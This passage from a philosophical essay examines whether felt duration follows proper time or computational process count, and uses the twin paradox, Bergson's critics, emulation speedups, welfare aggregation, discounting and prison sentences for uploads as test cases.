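Einstein had answered this argument before Bergson published it. Vinck describes a 1918 dialogue in which a critic claims that the two travellers are in equivalent situations, and a relativist replies that special relativity treats only frames moving at constant velocity as equivalent. Einstein then used general relativity to redo the calculation from the perspective of the traveller who turns around. During the turn, this traveller feels a gravitational field in which Earth is far higher up, so Earth's clocks run faster. The calculation gives the same difference in age.

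The effect of the turn grows with the length of the trip, because Earth's clocks gain more during the same turn when Earth is farther away. Herbert Dingle, who introduced the English translation of Bergson's book, was among those who objected that the effect should become negligible on a long enough trip.

After the book appeared, Einstein wrote to a friend that Bergson had made serious blunders, adding "may God forgive him", as Canales reports. The physicist Jean Becquerel and André Metz, who had written a book on relativity, also criticised it. Bergson answered both and kept reprinting his own book unchanged until 1931. Later he let the matter drop. According to his friend Édouard Le Roy, he said he lacked the mathematics to follow general relativity in the necessary detail.

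Canales defends Bergson by arguing that he accepted a difference between the twins' clocks whenever their accelerations differ, but Bergson's text does not support this. She quotes his statement that the slowing of moving clocks is as real as the shrinking of objects with distance. But Bergson is repeating his comparison with the painter's dwarf there, and he goes on to deny that an accelerated clock is behind when it returns.

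Vinck and Thompson admit the mistake and defend a narrower claim, that nobody experiences time dilation directly. This is correct, but both sides already accept it. Jill counts 70 heartbeats to the minute at any steady speed. Thompson adds that it makes no sense to say the traveller experiences a different time, because the slowing exists only relative to Earth's frame. That is a fair point about the rate at which time passes during the trip, but it does not apply to the total elapsed times, which are six years for Jill and ten for Jack.

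Others have tried to preserve part of Bergson's idea of a single time. Vinck follows the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who read it as a claim about perspective. On this reading, each life is a single flow from the inside, and we can think of two lives together only from the viewpoint of a mind that takes in both. This is compatible with clocks recording different elapsed times, but it no longer implies that Peter and Paul live through equal amounts of time.

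Thompson prefers the philosopher Steven Savitt's suggestion that duration is the passage of proper time along a worldline. Each worldline then has its own duration, a result Bergson wanted to avoid. Proper time still does not measure experience on this view, because Thompson holds that rhythms of duration may differ and that nobody can measure the experience of time passing.

### What survives the mistake

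Bergson illustrated his objection to measurement, which does not depend on the twin paradox, by supposing that every motion in the universe, including that of clocks, suddenly sped up in the same proportion. Physicists would find no difference, because each event would still coincide with the same clock reading. But Bergson thought that a consciousness not bound to the movements of molecules in the brain would notice, because it would be enriched less between sunrise and sunset.

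The example works only for a mind that does not speed up along with its brain. Bergson concedes in a footnote that the example loses its meaning if consciousness is merely a product of brain activity, a theory he rejected. Anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough for consciousness will say that nobody would notice the change. The example therefore doesn't show that lived duration can vary independently of every physical process. But we still cannot tell from clock readings alone how much anyone lives through, because the readings would be the same whether or not anyone's experience had changed.

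Bergson's objection applies to process count as much as to proper time. A proper time in seconds is itself a count of periods of caesium radiation. The formula for subjective time, S = τ × r/r₀, accurately compares an emulation's steps with an ordinary brain's, but it doesn't establish what living through one step amounts to, or whether a step completed a thousand times faster amounts to the same. Those who measure pain by proper time assume that every second at a given intensity contains the same amount of pain, and those who measure it by process count assume this of every step. Neither a better clock nor a more detailed count could prove either assumption.

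Process count starts from what happens inside a mind, which may make it seem closer to Bergson's view, but it divides the mind's activity into identical steps. For Bergson, this would be like marking points on the line that the finger leaves on the paper. He had suggested in earlier work that different kinds of animal live at different rhythms, according to their degree of consciousness, but he thought of these as differences in quality.

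Bergson allowed that one lived duration can be longer than another, although nobody can measure either. We might then say that Jack's ten-year toothache is longer to live through than Jill's six-year one, but we couldn't say how many times longer, which is a drawback of his view. A fast emulation might also live through more in an hour than the person at the next desk, but "1,000 times more" would describe only its computational steps.

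## What frame-independence requires of welfare totals

If Bergson is right, nobody can calculate an exact total of pain or happiness, because a total needs numbers. Anyone who still wants to add up experiences, for instance to decide which patient to treat first, has to assign a length to each experience. Relativity restricts which lengths they can use, because observers moving at different speeds should not reach different conclusions about who suffered more.

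### Two headaches

Jill's one-hour headache on the ship lasts 1 hour 40 minutes in Earth's frame. Jack, on Earth, has an equally intense headache that lasts 1 hour 20 minutes by his own watch. In Earth's frame, Jill's headache is 20 minutes longer than Jack's. In the ship's frame, Jack is moving, so his headache lasts 2 hours 13 minutes and hers lasts one hour. If coordinate time measured how bad a headache was, which patient a doctor should give a single dose of painkiller would depend on the reference frame.

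Nothing about either patient changes when the doctor speeds up, so coordinate time can't be the measure.

One could try to rescue coordinate time by thinning out the pain. If Jill's head throbs once a second by her watch, it throbs 3,600 times in all. In Earth's frame, those throbs take 6,000 seconds, so each second contains only 0.6 of a throb and perhaps only 0.6 as much pain. Multiplying 100 minutes by 0.6 gives 60, and a similar correction works in every other frame. But the correction factor is dτ/dt, the rate of Jill's watch in the chosen frame. With w for the badness of the pain at each moment, the corrected total is

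∫ w (dτ/dt) dt = ∫ w dτ

This is the proper-time measure again.

Another option is to use one frame for everybody. All observers can agree that Jill's headache lasts 100 minutes in Earth's frame, just as people in different countries can agree on the price of a house in yen. The difficulty is justifying the choice of frame. Cosmologists often use the frame in which the background radiation looks the same in all directions, which is convenient for describing galaxies. But Jill's motion relative to that radiation makes no difference to how her head feels, so it is hard to see why it should affect how bad the headache was.

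A welfare total should therefore be the same in every frame, without relying on a frame irrelevant to the experiences. Proper time (Mogensen's measure of objective duration) and process count both meet this requirement. They would give different totals if an emulation running at twice the speed of an ordinary brain took Jill's place on the ship.

| Measure | Headache on the ship (minutes) | Jack's headache (minutes) |
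|---|---|---|
| Coordinate time, Earth's frame | 100 | 80 |
| Coordinate time, ship's frame | 60 | 133 |
| Proper time | 60 | 80 |
| Process count (minutes' worth of an ordinary brain's steps) | 120 | 80 |

Jack's headache is worse than the emulation's when measured by proper time, but less bad when measured by process count. Observers in every frame will agree on both results, so frame-independence does not determine which measure to use. It is a weak requirement, since even a count of the sufferer's blinks would satisfy it.

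*utilitarianism and relativity realism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines two people on spaceships that pass each other so fast that each ship's clocks run at half speed in the other's frame. As they pass, one person receives a brain implant that gives five minutes of pleasure, and the other receives one that gives five minutes of discomfort. The two experiences would cancel out if the people were at rest relative to each other. But in the first person's frame the discomfort lasts ten minutes, so the implants do more harm than good, and in the second person's frame the pleasure lasts ten minutes, so they do more good than harm.

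The post concludes that we should consider rejecting the equality of frames in favor of one true rest frame that no experiment can detect. One commenter replied that moral philosophy cannot produce new knowledge about physics. Another suggested adding up happiness over the proper time along each person's worldline. A third, discussing a version in which the implants deliver separate bursts, suggested counting the bursts. Both proposals make the implants cancel out in every frame without requiring a hidden rest frame.

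If we measured happiness by an outside clock, we could improve a simulated world just by running it slowly whenever its inhabitants were happy. This is a problem for proper time as well as coordinate time, because a clock beside the computer would also record longer spells of happiness. Defenders of proper time have to accept that the slowdown would be an improvement. The objection would be just as strong if time were absolute, as Newton believed.

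### Infinite totals

A welfare total can also differ between frames because of where and when the experiences occur. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* examines this problem for moral theories that rank outcomes by total value. According to current physics, the universe is probably infinite and contains infinitely many happy and unhappy lives. The plain sum of their value is then positive infinity plus negative infinity, which is undefined, so under these theories no outcome would be better than any other.

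One solution, called expansionism, is to add up value in a particular order. It starts from a point in space and time, totals the value within a boundary around that point for each of two outcomes, and then expands the boundary. If one outcome's total becomes and stays larger, whatever the starting point, that outcome is better. This gives sensible results in simple cases. For example, a world with a row of happy lives at every moment is better than one with a single row that never recurs.

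Expansionism needs a measure of distance that covers both time and space. The obvious measure, which adds the squares of the two separations as in Pythagoras's theorem, gives different results in different reference frames. Wilkinson illustrates this problem using a planet called Erid, whose people will go on having identical, happy lives forever. If you visit, your spacecraft will disturb Erid's star and set the whole system moving, but if you pass by, the system will stay as it is. Nobody on Erid is better or worse off either way, so the two outcomes should be equally good.

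Suppose the disturbance from your visit sets Erid moving at 0.8 of light speed, and one happy life begins there each year by Erid's own clocks. We measure distance from the moment of your visit, counting a light-year as equal to a year. If you pass by, the boundary at a distance of 100 encloses 100 lives. If you visit, each new life begins 1⅔ years after the last and 1⅓ light-years away from it, a combined distance of about 2.13, so the same boundary encloses only 46. Expansionism therefore favours leaving Erid alone. In the frame of the moving Erid, the numbers are reversed, and expansionism favours the visit. Wilkinson shows that even a tiny speed makes the verdict depend on the frame.

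We could let everyone use their own frame, but then an agent could make an outcome better by speeding up, which Wilkinson finds absurd. We could also accept a ranking only when observers at all speeds agree on it, but then we couldn't compare even the two versions of Erid.

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius discussed a more promising repair, which is to subtract the squares instead of adding them. This gives the interval, the quantity that was the same in all three frames for the flashing beacon. If a traveller could attend both events, the interval is the proper time of a traveller who coasts from one to the other. If the events are too far apart for that, it gives a distance on which all observers agree. The tenth life on Erid now lies at an interval of 10 from the start whether or not you visited. The visit doesn't change the interval for any other life either, so the two outcomes tie.

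However, the interval is zero between any two events that a flash of light could connect, no matter how far apart they are. A boundary at even a tiny interval therefore encloses a region that stretches forever along the paths of light and may contain infinite value. Wilkinson's solution is that nobody can affect anything faster than light, so two outcomes of a choice differ only in the part of spacetime that the agent can still influence. If we measure intervals from a point in the agent's past, each boundary encloses only a finite portion of that part, so the difference in value within the boundary is finite too.

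Wilkinson's final rule ignores starting points that give infinite or undefined totals. One outcome is better than another if at least one remaining starting point puts its total permanently ahead and none puts it permanently behind. The rule as stated applies where gravity is negligible. Wilkinson adapts it to curved spacetime and expects it to work in most realistic cases, but does not prove this.

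In the repair, Wilkinson uses proper time only to decide the order in which to add up valuable events, which doesn't support measuring pain by proper time. The theory takes the value of each event as given, and an event can be anything from a stubbed toe to a whole life. We could value a year of toothache by the sufferer's watch or by the sufferer's brain processes, and then apply the same rule.

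The length of experiences matters only for Wilkinson's assumption that a finite region of spacetime can hold only finite value. Wilkinson assumes this because a brain needs some space and time to produce a given amount of pleasure. Someone who measures experience by process count can accept the assumption only if there is a limit to how fast minds can run.

### Discounting and the fast astronaut

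A more familiar way of making dates matter is to discount the future. Economists discount money because a dollar invested today will be worth more later, and uncertain benefits because they may never arrive. The disputed practice is to count welfare itself for less merely because it comes later. Cowen (2007) points out in *Caring about the Distant Future* that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death 200 years from now counts as much as 131.5 deaths 300 years from now.

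Cowen uses relativity to argue against discounting future well-being. Suppose a crew travels at nearly the speed of light and returns millions of years later, having hardly aged. Discounting makes their lives at that date worth almost nothing today, so should we save money by not giving them enough fuel to land? Cowen thinks it odd to "discount the well-being of people as their velocity increases". If we refuse to let the astronauts die, Cowen asks, how do they differ from everyone else who will be alive when they land?

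Cowen had posted a draft of this passage on Marginal Revolution a year earlier, in *The economics of relativity* (2006). The published version adds that other people's clocks speed up from a fast traveller's point of view. That is true over a whole round trip, but while the ship coasts, clocks on Earth run slow in its frame. The published version also recommends thinking of the universe as a four-dimensional block, in which distance in time is no better reason to discount welfare than distance in space.

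Anyone who discounts future welfare has to choose which time to discount by. A ship leaves Earth at 0.9987 of light speed and returns after 100 years on Earth, when its crew have aged 5 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a death at landing counts for less than a hundredth of a death at launch if we discount by Earth's calendar, and for about 78% of one if we discount by the crew's watches. In the frame of the outbound ship, launch and landing are 2,000 years apart, so if we discount by time in that frame, the death counts for practically nothing.

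Discounting by coordinate time therefore fails the same requirement as measuring headaches by it. But a discounter can reply that only the interval between the decision and the landing matters, not the crew's speed or age. That interval is 100 years for every observer, so it is the same for the crew and the people who meet them. This answers the complaint about velocity but not Cowen's other question, because the discounter still has to treat the lives of everyone at the landing, including the crew, as nearly worthless.

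Discounting by the interval also has the odd effect that distance in space reduces the discount for distance in time. A child born on Earth in 100 years would be discounted for 100 years, but a child born at the same time on a planet 99 light-years away would be discounted for only √(100² − 99²), or about 14, years. A discounter who wanted to favour people close to us would instead favour those near the limit of what we could ever reach.

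In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) gives an example that applies to any theory that treats time and space differently. Two inhabited planets are so far apart that no signal can pass between them while they exist. In their own frames they exist at the same time, but in the frame of a fast comet, one is created and destroyed before the other begins. If it mattered whether good lives occur together or one after another, the value of this world would depend on whether we used the planets' frames or the comet's, which Beckstead finds very hard to believe.

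Some defenders of discounting avoid the problem by appealing to who can help whom, on which all observers agree. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, argue that we have a special reason to care about people alive now, because only people alive now can help them, while our successors can help those who come later. They reject the idea that present welfare is simply more valuable. They compare our situation to a mining accident in which rescuers can crawl from shaft A to shaft B but not back. The miners in shaft A should give priority to their own injured, since nobody in shaft B can reach them.

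This argument depends on which events can influence which others, and that is the same in every frame. A returning astronaut and a person standing at the landing site can influence the same future events and be helped by the same past ones, so the argument applies equally to both. It may not justify much discounting, however, since future people may be unable to undo harm we cause them now.

Discounting and duration are separate factors in a welfare total. Someone who gives next century's headaches half weight still has to specify how long each one lasts.

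### Four years in prison

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how long an upload should serve if a court sentences it to four years in prison. At a speedup of 1,000, the upload would run through as many steps in four wall-clock years as an ordinary brain does in 4,000. If the court instead counted four years' worth of steps, the upload would be free in 35 hours. A human prisoner on a ship that flies out and back at 0.8 of light speed raises a similar question.

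| Sentence | Time on Earth | Clock beside the prisoner | Ordinary brain's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human on the ship, four years by Earth's calendar | 4 years | 2.4 years | 2.4 years' worth |
| Human on the ship, four years by the ship's clock | 6⅔ years | 4 years | 4 years' worth |
| Upload on Earth, four years by the clock | 4 years | 4 years | 4,000 years' worth |
| Upload on Earth, four years' worth of steps | 35 hours | 35 hours | 4 years' worth |

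A prisoner on a faster ship could age a single afternoon before returning home, while four years passed on Earth. Hardly anyone would say that this prisoner had spent four years in prison. If a prison sentence is meant to take a certain amount of the prisoner's life, the time that passes for other people is the wrong measure of it, for uploads as much as for humans.

But that does not settle how long the upload should serve, because the court's clock and the clock beside the computer agree. The ship's prisoner may have completed the sentence after four years of ship time because the prisoner has experienced four years' worth of boredom, regret and letters home. If so, the upload has completed its sentence after 35 hours. Or the prisoner may have completed it because four years of proper time have passed, in which case the upload has barely started after 35 hours. The ship case gives us no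 reason to prefer either explanation.

The answer also depends on what the punishment is for. If the aim is to protect the public, the court should measure how long the offender is away from everyone else. The prisoner who serves four years of ship time is away for 6⅔ years on Earth, and the upload that serves four years' worth of steps is away for a day and a half. A court with only this aim could ignore the prisoner's experience. A sentence meant to deter others should be measured by whatever they dread, which might be the years of confinement or the years of their children's lives they would miss.

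If the aim is reform, the case for measuring a sentence by process count is much stronger, since learning a trade or coming to regret a crime takes a certain amount of thinking. In *Enhanced punishment*, a blog post about future technology and prison sentences, Roache imagines running an uploaded criminal's mind a million times faster than normal. The criminal could then serve 1,000 years in less than nine hours and undergo several hundred years of rehabilitation the same day. This would cost the taxpayer far less than keeping someone alive in a cell for centuries. Roache later added a note that the post does not advocate these punishments.

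Retribution depends most directly on the disputed measure, because it aims to make the offender undergo a certain amount of hardship. Roache assumes that the accelerated criminal would serve 1,000 years. By proper time, the sentence would last less than nine hours, however many thoughts the criminal had. To choose between these figures, a retributive court would first have to decide how long the experience lasted.

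Even by process count, a longer sentence is not always harsher. Roache also suggested that prisoners could be given longer lives to serve longer sentences. A commenter on the post pointed out that most convicts prefer life in prison to death, so the extra centuries might benefit the people they were meant to punish. Similarly, if an upload's life in prison were even slightly worth living, running the upload a million times faster would, by process count, add to its welfare.

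## How time dilation differs from running a program faster

By the formula N = ∫ r dτ, a mind goes through fewer steps between two events if less proper time passes along its worldline or if its process rate r falls. Time dilation reduces the proper time without changing r, while running a program on slower hardware reduces r without changing the proper time. Faster hardware raises r. The argument from relativity depends on the assumption that both changes affect experience in the same way. We can test this assumption by making the two changes equally large.

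### Four minds over ten years

Jack stays on Earth for ten years while Jill flies out and back at 0.8 of the speed of light. During the trip, one emulation of Jill's brain runs on Earth at 0.6 of human speed. A second runs on the ship at 5/3 of human speed, just enough to cancel the time dilation.

| Mind | Proper time (years) | Process rate (ordinary brain = 1) | Process count (years' worth of an ordinary brain's steps) |
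|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, on Earth | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Jill, on the ship | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Slow emulation, on Earth | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Fast emulation, on the ship | 6 | 5/3 | 10 |

The two measures agree about Jack and Jill but disagree about the emulations. By proper time, the slow emulation lives through ten years and the fast one through six. By process count, it is the other way round.

In Earth's frame, Jill and the slow emulation both think at 0.6 of the ordinary speed for the whole ten years, Jill because of her ship's motion and the emulation because engineers slowed it. If Jack reads a book a week, he finishes 522 by the reunion, while Jill and the emulation, with the same reading habits, finish 313 each. If Jill and the emulation both have toothache throughout, each has six years of it by process count, but by proper time Jill has six years and the emulation has ten.

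Jill's six years of experience could be due to either her proper time or her process count, because both are six years, but only the emulation's process count is six years. We can infer that it experiences as much as Jill does only if we already know that process count determined how much she experienced. The appeal to relativity was supposed to establish this, but it doesn't, because her case fits both explanations.

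Jack and the fast emulation also have equal process counts and different proper times. But the fast emulation combines dilation with a speedup, so we can't use it to compare the two.

*The subject in subjective time* argues that the slow emulation's experience could not run ahead of its processing and finish after six years. If all of someone's mental functions slowed down but their experience kept its old pace, they would experience a conversation before it took place. The emulation's toothache must therefore be spread over the full ten years on the clock beside it, but this does not settle how much pain those years contain.

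### The watch in the room

Time dilation slows everything on the ship by the same factor, so Jill's brain stays in step with her watch. Mogensen similarly argues that if time itself slowed down, we would slow down with it and presumably would not notice. We would, however, expect to feel a mismatch between our own speed and the speed of outside events.

Running a program on faster or slower hardware creates such a mismatch because it changes the program's speed but not the speed of a watch beside it. If the slow emulation counts seconds at what seems to it a normal pace, it reaches 60 when the watch on the desk has advanced 100 seconds. The fast emulation on the ship reaches 60 when a watch on the ship has advanced 36 seconds.

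The mismatch extends to measurements of the speed of light. When Jill times a flash of light with her watch, she gets 300,000 kilometres per second, as physicists in every coasting laboratory do. An emulation with a speedup of 1,000 that timed the flash by its own thoughts would get 300 kilometres per subjective second. A radio message to a computer 15,000 kilometres away would take a twentieth of a second, during which the emulation could do 50 seconds' worth of human thinking. Process count can be a good measure of something, but it isn't another version of proper time, because using it in place of proper time in the formulas of relativity would require a different speed of light for every mind.

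A mind can therefore detect a change in its own speed locally. The slow emulation can do so just by looking at the desk, whereas Jill cannot detect her time dilation from inside the ship.

Arstila (2012), in *Time slows down during accidents*, describes something like this in a patient whom Parkinson's disease had made very slow. The patient's movements seemed normal to him until he timed them, but the clock on the ward wall seemed to be "going exceptionally fast". The case is only a partial model of a slow emulation, because his thoughts may not have slowed as much as his movements. Still, he could discover the change without leaving the ward.

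Even an emulation that had always run fast could discover its speed by timing its thoughts with the watch and comparing the times with published figures for humans. It would lack this evidence only if everything it could observe were sped up by the same factor, as in a sealed simulated world.

### Which mind is slower

While Jill coasts away from Earth, her clocks run at 0.6 of the usual rate in Earth's frame, and Earth's clocks run at 0.6 of the usual rate in hers. Neither description is more correct. Running a program faster is not symmetric in this way. If an emulation thinks 1,000 times faster than its programmer, both will agree on which of them is faster and by how much.

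Two minds side by side could not each be slower than the other, because if they started the same crossword together, each would have to finish after the other. Jack and Jill avoid this contradiction because, while they are apart, their frames differ in which distant events are simultaneous.

Time dilation is reciprocal between clocks in steady relative motion, but not in general. Gravitational time dilation is one-sided. When physicists compared clocks in Garching and Braunschweig, people in both towns could agree that the Garching clock ran faster. A defender of the analogy would do better to compare a speedup to height in a gravitational field than to motion.

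### What each mind sees

A mind's view of distant clocks also depends on how long their light takes to arrive. On Jill's way out, each flash from an Earth clock has farther to travel than the one before, so the flashes reach her more widely spaced. Through a telescope, she sees Earth's clocks run at a rate of

√((1 − v/c)/(1 + v/c)) = √(0.2/1.8) = 1/3

On the way back, each flash has a shorter distance to travel than the one before, and she sees the clocks run at three times their normal rate. Each leg takes three years by her watch. So she sees one year pass on Earth during the first leg and nine during the second, for a total of ten years.

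We can check the first figure from Earth's side. Jill turns round five years after departure by Earth's calendar, when she is four light-years away. The light that reaches her at that moment left Earth four years earlier, one year after she did. In the outbound frame, 1.8 years have passed on Earth when she turns. This figure is higher because it accounts for the light's travel time.

Jack sees Jill's clock run at the same two rates, but for different lengths of time. The light from her turn doesn't reach him until year nine. Until then he sees her clock run at one third of its normal rate, so it advances three years. In the last year he sees it run at triple speed, so it advances three more.

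Changing a program's speed has a simpler effect on what it sees. The slow emulation on Earth sees everything around it run at 1⅔ times its usual speed, in every direction and for as long as the emulation runs. In the table, a rate of 1 means the clock seems to run normally relative to the mind's own pace of thought.

| Mind | Watch beside it | Earth's clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1 | 1 |
| Jill | 1 | 1/3 going out, 3 coming back |
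| Slow emulation, on Earth | 1⅔ | 1⅔ |
| Fast emulation, on the ship | 0.6 | 0.2 going out, 1.8 coming back |

The research group Rethink Priorities suggests that fast-experiencing animals perceive the world roughly as if it were slowed down. As with a fast emulation, the slowing would apply to everything in view, including the nearest objects.

Colours would also differ, because the Doppler effect changes the frequency of light as well as the apparent rate of clocks. Green light from Earth would reach Jill as infrared on the way out and as ultraviolet on the way back, so she could not see it without instruments. An emulation on a desk would receive ordinary colours from its camera, but it might need a faster camera, because at a speedup of 1,000, one that takes 60 pictures a second would supply a new picture only every 17 subjective seconds.

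The amount of Earth's history Jill sees does not measure how much she experiences. Both legs of her trip have the same proper time and process count, but she sees nine times as much of Earth's history on the second. The rate at which she sees events on Earth unfold depends partly on how her distance from Earth is changing, which has nothing to do with the length of her experience.

Gravity can remove this complication. Suppose Jill spends the ten years on a station hovering near a black hole, at a depth where clocks run at 0.6 of the rate on Earth. We can ignore the journeys there and back. To keep her weight near normal, the black hole would need the mass of about a trillion suns, far more than any known black hole has, but the laws of physics allow it. Jill ages six years. Everyone agrees that her clocks run slower, and she sees Earth's clocks run at a steady 1⅔ times their usual rate.

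Earth's clocks look exactly the same to the slow emulation as they do to Jill, and everyone agrees that the emulation is slow too. So a case of time dilation can match a case of slow software in reciprocity and in how fast distant clocks seem to run. The remaining difference, which matters most to the analogy, is that a nearby watch keeps pace with Jill's brain but runs much faster than the emulation.

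### Comparing thoughts with the world

Nobody can yet ask an emulation how a speedup feels. The closest evidence comes from people in accidents who say that the world slowed down. One theory is that they were comparing outside events with their own racing thoughts, and such a comparison could give different results for a speedup and for time dilation.

Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, wants to defend the natural idea that an experience of an event lasts as long as the event seems to last. Accidents in which time seems to slow down appear to refute it. If a climber falls for one second but the fall seems to take ten, the idea implies that her experience of falling continues for nine seconds after she hits the ground.

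Phillips replies that we perceive how long an event lasts only relative to other things, including our own stream of thinking, imagining and remembering. The climber perceives her fall as lasting as long as a great deal of thought, and it does, because she thinks a great deal in that second. Her experience can therefore end when the fall does.

This also explains why survivors often say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. From everyday life, they know roughly how much they can think in a second and how much usually happens around them in that time. They can judge by their thoughts, which makes the world seem slow, or by the world, which makes their thoughts seem fast. In a 1977 survey of people who had believed they were about to die, 78% reported a change in the passage of time and 68% reported faster thoughts.

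Arstila gives a similar account and adds that fast thinking may feel normal until we compare it with events outside us. People in danger may notice that objects have moved less than usual by the time they shift their attention. Our sense of what is normal also adapts. This could explain why coffee, which takes effect gradually, does not make the world appear in slow motion.

A rival explanation is that frightening events leave richer memories, which make them seem longer afterwards. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) suggested this in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* after dropping volunteers 31 metres into a net while a hand-held device tested the speed of their vision. The volunteers could not see rapid changes any better than usual, yet they judged their own falls to have lasted 36% longer than other people's.

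Arstila objects that thoughts can speed up without any improvement in early visual processing, and that the study did not report whether the volunteers had felt time slow down. Survivors of real accidents have also carried out long series of deliberate actions within a few seconds, which is hard to explain by memory alone. These actions are fair evidence that thought sometimes speeds up, but they don't support the hundredfold increase some survivors describe, which Arstila also doubts.

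If the comparison theories are right, they apply to speedups but not to time dilation. Jill's thoughts run at their usual pace relative to everything in her cabin, so she has no reason to feel that time is dragging or flying. She may see through her telescope that events on Earth run slowly and then quickly, but that would be like watching a film at the wrong speed in an otherwise normal room. By contrast, an emulation that had just been greatly sped up would see everything around it slow down, including the watch beside it.

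This helps a defender of process count somewhat, because a speedup would at least be felt. But the feeling depends on how fast the mind runs relative to its surroundings, and process count doesn't depend on that ratio. Phillips discusses the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's thought experiment about Speeded-Up Earth, a planet where everything happens twice as fast as it does here. Phillips holds that its inhabitants would experience duration exactly as we do. Peacocke uses the case to argue the opposite, while David Chalmers has expressed sympathy with Phillips's view. Phillips concedes, crediting Lee, that a gradual speedup of people who stay conscious throughout needs more careful thought.

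On Phillips's view, doubling a mind's process rate makes no difference to its felt duration if its surroundings speed up to match. The felt difference could also fade while the process rate stayed high. After a month at its new speed, an emulation might have adapted so well that a watch that once seemed slow looked normal. Or it might have a headache while its camera and microphone were off, leaving it no outside events to compare with its thoughts. In each case, it would still complete 1,000 hours' worth of steps in every hour.

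Lee raises a further doubt about whether fast thinking is enough. He argues that a large amount of thought produces an experience of duration only if the brain has some mechanism that uses the amount of thought to track time.

The comparison theories can also fit the rival view. Phillips's climber has an experience that lasts one second and contains an unusual amount of thought, and someone who measures experience by proper time would describe a fast emulation the same way. Phillips explains how durations appear to us and takes no position on how to measure pain, so the theory is no reason to prefer either measure. But it shows how the world can appear slow to a mind whose experience lasts no longer than the time measured by a clock.

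*The subject in subjective time* tries to connect slow motion more closely to the self. If your thoughts were sped up one at a time, you would at first notice only that your mind was racing. At some point the world would seem to slow down, and the thesis suggests that the speedup would then have reached the thoughts that are you, rather than the thoughts you are having. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a speedup would only be a case of racing thoughts. But the test works only if you can see something that has not sped up with you. It could not detect the effect of time dilation on Jill, because time dilation affects everything in her cabin equally.

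### What the two cases have in common

A defender of process count can accept all these differences and still keep the analogy. According to this reply, the two cases only need to be alike in that time in the outside world does not determine how much a mind lives through. Jill lives through six years while ten pass on Earth, and an emulation may live through 1,000 hours while one passes in the office.

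The reply does answer one objection, that an emulation cannot have had 1,000 hours of experience because only one hour has passed. Before Einstein, this could have seemed decisive, since people assumed that the same amount of time passed for everyone. Because elapsed time can differ between clocks, the objector now has to specify which clock measured the hour.

However, the objector can easily point to the clock beside the computer. For Jill, "the outside world" meant Earth, whose clocks followed a different worldline from hers, while for the emulation it means the office, whose clocks follow practically the same worldline as the computer. Jill's case gives us a reason to distrust distant clocks, but not a good clock that stays with the mind throughout, because her own watch gave the right answer.

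The shared feature therefore supports only the conclusion that two minds can have different amounts of experience between the same two events. Dreamless sleep already made this plausible. Under relativity, the amounts can differ even if both people stay awake and think at the normal rate.

A better argument from Jill to the emulation starts with why we trust her watch. Imagine a universe in which motion slows watches but not living bodies. Jill comes home with six years on her watch, but she has ten years of memories and as many grey hairs as Jack, and she has read all 522 books. Hardly anyone would insist that she had lived through only six years. We would say that her watch had run slow. So perhaps, in the real universe, we accept the watch's six years only because that figure matches what happened in her brain.

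This argument has some force. It suggests that we would not trust a single instrument over everything that had happened in a person's body and mind. But in the imagined universe, the watch is out of sync with Jill's hair and bones as well as her thoughts. We could reject its reading because it doesn't match most of what is on the ship, without giving thoughts special authority. With the emulation on the desk, it is the thoughts that are out of sync with everything else, including the watch, the desk and the atoms in its own chips.

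A defender of proper time will say that the other things around the computer agree because they all measure something real, the time that has passed at the computer's location. A defender of process count can reply that there is nothing to measure beyond this agreement, and that a mind has no reason to measure its life by the pace of the things around it.

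## Whether duration is more than the agreement of clocks

We can check a clock only against other clocks, not against time itself. *Forget time* (Rovelli, 2009) retells the story of how Galileo timed a swinging chandelier in Pisa cathedral by his pulse and counted the same number of beats in every swing. Doctors later used pendulum clocks to check their patients' pulses, so each was used to test the other.

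Grünbaum (1973), in *Spatial and temporal congruence in physics*, asks whether a clock that shows two intervals to be equal detects an equality that was already there, or whether there is no equality until we choose a clock. If equality depends on the choice of clock, proper time is only what well-behaved processes have in common. A defender of process count can then ask why a mind should measure its life by other processes instead of its own.

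### Choosing which processes are uniform

In *The Measure of Time*, first published in French in 1898, the mathematician Poincaré (1913) argued that we have no direct intuition of equal durations. He held that saying as much time passes between noon and one o'clock as between two and three means nothing until we adopt a definition, for example that every swing of a certain pendulum takes equally long.

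A pendulum's rate varies with temperature and air pressure, so scientists corrected it by the stars, which amounts to defining every rotation of the Earth as equally long. But by Poincaré's day, many astronomers thought that the tides were slowing the Earth's rotation, because the Moon seemed to be speeding up more than Newton's theory allowed.

According to Poincaré, astronomers could say that the Earth was running slow, even though its rotation was the standard, because they had implicitly adopted another definition of time. They chose the time that makes the equations of mechanics as simple as possible. They could have kept the Earth as a perfect clock without contradicting any observation, but the laws of motion would have become more complicated. He concluded that we have no right to call one watch true and another false, and can say only that it is more convenient to go by one of them.

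A bad choice of clock can be very inconvenient. Suppose we define Jill's heartbeats as equally long, and she runs upstairs, so that her pulse rises from 70 to 140 beats a minute by an ordinary watch. Under this definition, until her pulse slows, the Earth turns at half its former speed, pendulums swing half as fast, and light from the Moon takes twice as long to arrive. No observation could refute this description, but the laws of physics would have to include the effects of Jill's exertion.

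The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach called choices of this kind coordinative definitions, because they tie an abstract idea such as "equal length" to a physical thing such as a rigid rod. Siitonen's *Reichenbach on Space and Time* applies the idea to duration. A timekeeper clocks one runner at four minutes, resets the watch, and clocks another at four minutes. Did the watch run at the same rate both times? A second watch could test the first, but then we would need a third to test the second.

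Reichenbach argues in *The Philosophical Significance of the Theory of Relativity* that we are free to choose a definition, but experiments determine what follows from it, so not every statement about duration is arbitrary. He also denied that the simplest description is the truest. A room can be described as 21 feet or 7 yards long, and both descriptions state the same fact.

A defender of process count could argue that if physicists prefer caesium atoms to thoughts as clocks only because caesium gives simpler equations, perhaps we may choose differently when we are interested in minds.

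Poincaré helps this defender less than one might expect. He thought we know the order of our own experiences but not how much time separates them. He also compared two people's minds to two worlds that cannot penetrate each other, and wondered whether measuring both by one standard was like measuring length with a gram. Like Bergson's objection to measurement, this doubt applies to counting steps as much as to counting seconds.

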